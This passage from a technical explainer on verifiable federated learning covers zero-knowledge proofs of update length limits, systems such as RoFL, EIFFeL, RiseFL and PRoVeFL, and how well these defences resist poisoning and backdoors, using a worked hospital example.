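Suppose hospital A's update is (2, −1, 2) and the federation admits updates with a length of at most 4. A's update has a length of $\sqrt{4+1+4}=3$. Square roots are awkward to prove, so A shows instead that the squared length, 9, is at most 16:

1. A commits to each of the three numbers.
2. It proves that each number lies between −8 and 7. Adding 8 gives 10, 7 and 10, which all fit into four bits.
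3. It commits to the squares 4, 1 and 4, and proves that they belong to the numbers from step 1. If $C=g^xh^r$ is the commitment to $x$, then $C^x=g^{x^2}h^{rx}$ is a commitment to $x^2$, so A only has to show that it used the same hidden $x$ as the exponent.
4. The server multiplies the three new commitments to get a commitment to 9, and divides $g^{16}$ by it to get a commitment to 7, the distance from the limit.
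5. A proves that this distance isn't negative. It commits to the bits 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, proves that each is 0 or 1, and shows that they add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

With the update (6, 0, 0), the distance would be 16 − 36 = −20. Negative numbers wrap around to very large ones, so no five bits would match. Step 2 prevents a long update from passing because its sum of squares wraps around to a small number. If the system calculated modulo 101, for example, the squares of (10, 1, 0) would add up to 101, which counts as 0, and the update would seem to have no length.

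The proof works regardless of how A got its numbers. Exactly 257 whole-number vectors meet this length limit, and at most one of them is the result of A's training. Hospital D could pass by making up (1, 1, 1) or by submitting (0, 0, 0), which returns the model unchanged and meets every length limit.

### RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and RiseFL

Four systems apply such rules to updates that the server can't read.

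| System | Rule | Who checks a client's proof |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Limit on the length or on the largest value | The server |
| EIFFeL | Any public rule made up of additions and multiplications | The other clients, supervised by the server |
| ACORN | Range of each value, plus limits on the length, the largest value or the number of non-zero values | The server |
| RiseFL | Limit on the length, tested by random projections | The server |

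The proof must cover the same numbers that the server adds up. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that ordinary secure aggregation doesn't guarantee a correct total if clients use inconsistent masks. Their clients therefore send commitments instead of masked numbers, and the proofs refer directly to those commitments. ACORN's clients still send masked updates and separately prove that these contain the numbers being checked. Rizzini and colleagues describe two further proofs in ACORN, one for the range of those numbers and one for any other limits the application needs.

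RiseFL reduces the number of values a client has to square. In a simplified version, the server picks random plus and minus signs, and the client adds up its numbers with those signs and squares the result. For (2, −1, 2), the four essentially different choices of signs give 9, 25, 1 and 1, and their average is 9, the true squared length. A few dozen such sums can replace a million squares, though they leave some uncertainty about the exact length. The client has to commit to its update before it sees the signs. Otherwise, if all three signs were plus, it could submit (50, −50, 0), and the sum would be 0.

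*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another. Each client secret-shares its update and its proof among the others, who use their shares to calculate shares of the result. In simplified form, a result of 0 means that the update complies. If A complies, B, C, D and E might hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, which fall on a straight line through 0. If D reports 9 instead of 6 to get A rejected, the other three values still fall on that line, so the server can correct D's value.

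This works within limits. With $n$ shares, of which any $t$ are enough to rebuild the secret, the server can correct $q$ false shares and $e$ missing ones if

$$2q+e < n-t+1.$$

For hospital A, $n=4$ and $t=2$, so the right-hand side is 3. The server can tolerate one liar among the four, but not one liar and one lost connection. EIFFeL removes any update that fails the check and continues with the others. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a system that could only detect bad updates would have to abandon the round, so a single attacker could stop the training permanently.

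RoFL and EIFFeL need an honest server for filtering, though not for the clients' privacy. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues see no need to guard against a server that lets a bad update through, because the server wants good updates, but that reasoning fails if the server is working with D. According to the comparison in *PRoVeFL*, RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN don't let anyone verify the server's aggregation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* notes that RiseFL does not verify the server's filtering decisions. A federation that uses any of these systems also needs the checks on the admission set and the sum.

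EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per training round with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, on a digit-recognition task. RoFL seems to be much slower, though the figures come from different tests and don't give an exact ratio. In tests by PRoVeFL's developers, RoFL needed 278 seconds and 0.8 GB of communication for a model with 62,000 parameters, and 4,742 seconds and 11.4 GB for one with 818,000. In all four systems, the work doesn't depend on how many steps a client trained for, which is the main reason these proofs are less demanding than proofs of training.

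Some systems prove that more elaborate rules were followed. In *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025), the server has a clean dataset, as in FLTrust. Clients encrypt their updates with functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The clients then prove that their encrypted updates and key shares satisfy the required relations. Cai and colleagues designed a new filter because they found existing ones either too weak against adaptive attackers or too complex to prove quickly. They assume that the server follows the protocol and that at least two clients are honest.

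ZORRO (2025) applies the idea to split learning, in which a client trains some layers of a network and a server trains the rest. The clients prove that they ran a defence algorithm, but as with a length limit, the proof protects against poisoning only as well as the algorithm does.

### What a length limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits against backdoors in classifiers for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Without a limit, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or by 100 for the photographs. A suitable limit stopped this, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

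An attacker who took part in every round did better, though how much better depended on the target. The limit kept the success rate below 10 per cent for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones. For rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs of one airline's planes took 500 rounds. Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates hardly correct the error. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no length limit can prevent this without also stopping the model from learning rare cases, such as hospital E's rare disease.

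They consider a persistent attacker unlikely among hundreds of thousands of phones because the server picks a new random selection each round, but a hospital takes part every time. One dishonest hospital among five is also 20 per cent of the participants, whereas the main tests assumed less than 5 per cent. In the digit test, even the backdoor for common inputs succeeded more than half the time once attackers controlled 27 per cent of the selected clients. The encouraging results for phones may therefore not apply to the hospitals.

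The limit also has to suit the stage of training. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a limit that is right in round 1 lets an attacker send too large an update in round 50. If the limit is too tight, honest clients have to shorten their updates so much that training slows down. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The median tolerates false reports from up to half the clients, so clients don't have to prove the lengths they report.

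In the hospital example, the median is 1.0 and the limit is 1.5. E has to shorten its update from 4.0 to 1.5, which brings the average down from 1.6 to 1.1. If E submits 4.0 anyway, RoFL's server discards the update and marks E as corrupt.

### Proving which updates the server selected

Some filters are harder for a server to prove than others. The median and Krum need sorting or many comparisons, and the proof has to follow the same steps whatever the data, because steps that varied with the data would reveal something about it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* therefore uses a rule that consists mostly of additions and multiplications.

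Each client scales its update to a standard length. It publishes commitments to the scaled numbers and to the original length, and gives the server the values themselves. The server adds up the scaled updates and calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the sum, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It drops the updates below a threshold $T$ and averages the rest at their original lengths. To avoid divisions and square roots, the proof uses the equivalent test

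$$\langle \bar w,w_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2\,\lVert\bar w\rVert^2\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2
\quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w,w_i\rangle\ge 0,$$

where $w_i$ is client $i$'s scaled update and $\bar w$ is the sum.

Suppose the hospitals train a two-parameter model, with a standard length of 5 and a threshold of 0.9. The first four updates already have length 5, and E scales its update of (20, 0) down to (5, 0). The sum is (19, 14), so the right-hand side of the first condition is 0.81 · 557 · 25 ≈ 11,279.

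| Hospital | Scaled update | Product with the sum | Square | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 113 | 12,769 | Yes |
| B | (4, 3) | 118 | 13,924 | Yes |
| C | (4, 3) | 118 | 13,924 | Yes |
| D, invented | (3, 4) | 113 | 12,769 | Yes |
| E | (5, 0) | 95 | 9,025 | No |

The second condition rejects updates that point the opposite way. Without it, an update of (−3, −4) would pass because it has the same square as A's.

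The server commits to a 1 for each hospital it selects and a 0 for E. It proves that these bits follow from the test, multiplies each update by its bit, and proves that the published model is the average of the selected updates. The result is (3.5, 3.5). With E included, it would have been (6.8, 2.8).

Anyone can check the proofs, but they don't reveal the updates, which hospitals the server dropped, or how many. This gives attackers less feedback for adapting their updates to the threshold. It also means that E can't check whether the server rejected its updates, so it could train for fifty rounds without influencing the model and have no evidence to support a complaint. The paper mentions that publishing the list of excluded clients would make the proof simpler, and that may well be the better choice for five hospitals with a contract.

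### What "end-to-end" covers

The proofs cover the steps from the clients' commitments to the published model. They don't cover local training, so D's invented update passes. The design leaves out secure aggregation, so the server sees every update in plain form. Checking that clients scaled their updates correctly is optional. Without that check, the guarantee relies on the assumption that the server doesn't collude with a client over a wrongly scaled update.

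The rule also has a gap, because cosine similarity ignores length. The server restores the original lengths before averaging, and the published protocol limits them only to prevent numerical overflow. In the one-number example, all positive updates point in the same direction, so if D submitted 493, the server would select it, publish an average of 100 and prove that it had followed the rule. A length limit like RoFL's would close this gap.

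The experiments covered three datasets and six attacks, with 10 to 40 per cent of the clients malicious. The table compares accuracy under attack with the accuracy of plain averaging when there is no attack.

| Rule | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, an earlier filter that is impractical to prove | 1.8 |
| The provable rule | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum, given the true number of attackers | 4.1 |

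Making the filter provable therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, leaving it roughly as good as the median. The provable rule did worst on an artificial dataset when 40 per cent of participants were attackers. One attack there cut its accuracy from 92 to about 80 per cent, while the median's stayed between about 87 and 90 per cent. None of the six attacks was a backdoor, so the results provide little evidence about how the rule handles hidden misbehaviour.

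For 100 clients and a model with a million parameters, producing the proofs takes an estimated 147 seconds and checking them 86 seconds. With 1,000 clients, the estimates rise to 30 minutes for producing and 14 minutes for checking. The optional scaling check adds 156 seconds of work for each client. A hospital federation that trains for hours between rounds could tolerate these delays.

### PRoVeFL: filtering encrypted updates

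*PRoVeFL* hides the updates from the servers as well and supports more filters, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The clients encrypt their updates in a form that allows calculations on the encrypted values. Before the servers jointly decrypt a result, all its values are multiplied by the same secret random number. The servers see only the multiplied values, which keep the same order by size as the originals.

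Suppose the random number is 7 and the servers apply Krum to the hospitals' updates of 9, 10, 11, 10 and 40 tenths. Krum squares distances, so the factor of 7 makes every score 49 times too large. B and D score 49 instead of 1, A and C score 98, and E scores 85,309. B and D still tie for the lowest score, so the servers can choose correctly without knowing the updates. Another server checks the calculation against the clients' commitments. The servers may then adopt D's invented number, and their proof that they applied Krum would still be valid.

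The multiplication leaves the ratios between distances visible. The servers see the squared distance between A and B as 49 and that between B and E as 44,100, so they can work out that E is 30 times as far from B as A is. Even that may be sensitive when a rare disease is involved.

The published protocol has a more serious leak. Clients publish $g^x$ for each parameter $x$ without the random factor $h^r$, so anyone can compute $g^1$, $g^2$, $g^3$ and so on until one matches, and would find D's 10 on the tenth try. Even for a 32-bit number, a standard algorithm needs only about 100,000 steps to find $x$. An implementer should add the random factor and adapt the checks to match.

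In tests on CIFAR-10, models trained with the three filters reached about 90 per cent accuracy without an attack, with or without encryption, and lost little accuracy when 40 per cent of the clients were malicious. The overhead depends heavily on the filter. Each of the two servers needed 1.5 seconds of computation for a simple limit on the largest value, with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters. The table shows how much data the system sent for a model of the same size.

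| Filter | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust | 0.026 GB | 0.26 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Krum | 0.11 GB | 13 GB |

Krum needs so much because it compares every pair of clients. For each pair of clients, its check also requires one pairing per parameter. A pairing is a relatively slow cryptographic operation that lets a verifier check products of committed numbers. Five hospitals form ten pairs, so a model with a million parameters requires ten million pairings per round. PRoVeFL's own complexity analysis includes the number of parameters but not the number of client pairs.

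### Using a filter beside a proof of training

A proof that the server followed the rule settles disputes about the server's conduct, but not about the rule itself. For example, the cosine rule drops Hospital E's update even though it is honest. EIFFeL guarantees that every honest client's update counts, but only because its definition of an honest client requires an update that passes the check. If the length limit is 3, E does not meet that definition unless the specification tells clients to shorten long updates.

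A limit on the length of updates provides some of the protection against sabotage that a proof of training does. A proof of training confines an attacker to poisoning data. Lycklama and colleagues found that, under a length limit, attackers who trained normally on poisoned data were at least about 60 per cent as successful as those who crafted their updates freely. A federation that mainly fears backdoors could therefore start with the limit, which takes far less computation. One that fears free-riders needs evidence of training, because a free-rider can invent an update short enough to pass the limit.

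The filter is still useful in federations that prove training. In the earlier example, B's relabelled scans gave an update of −6.0 and pulled the verified average from 1.44 down to 0.04, although all five hospitals had trained as specified. If the specification shortens every update to at most 3, B contributes −3.0 and E contributes 3.0, and the average is 0.44. The error is still large, but smaller than without the limit. When nobody poisons the data, the same limit moves the average from 1.44 to 1.24, because it shortens E's update.

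A client that already proves its training can also show in the same proof, with little extra work, that it stayed within the limit. A hospital would still pass both checks if it relabelled a few rare scans before registering them, then trained as specified and stayed within the limit in every round.
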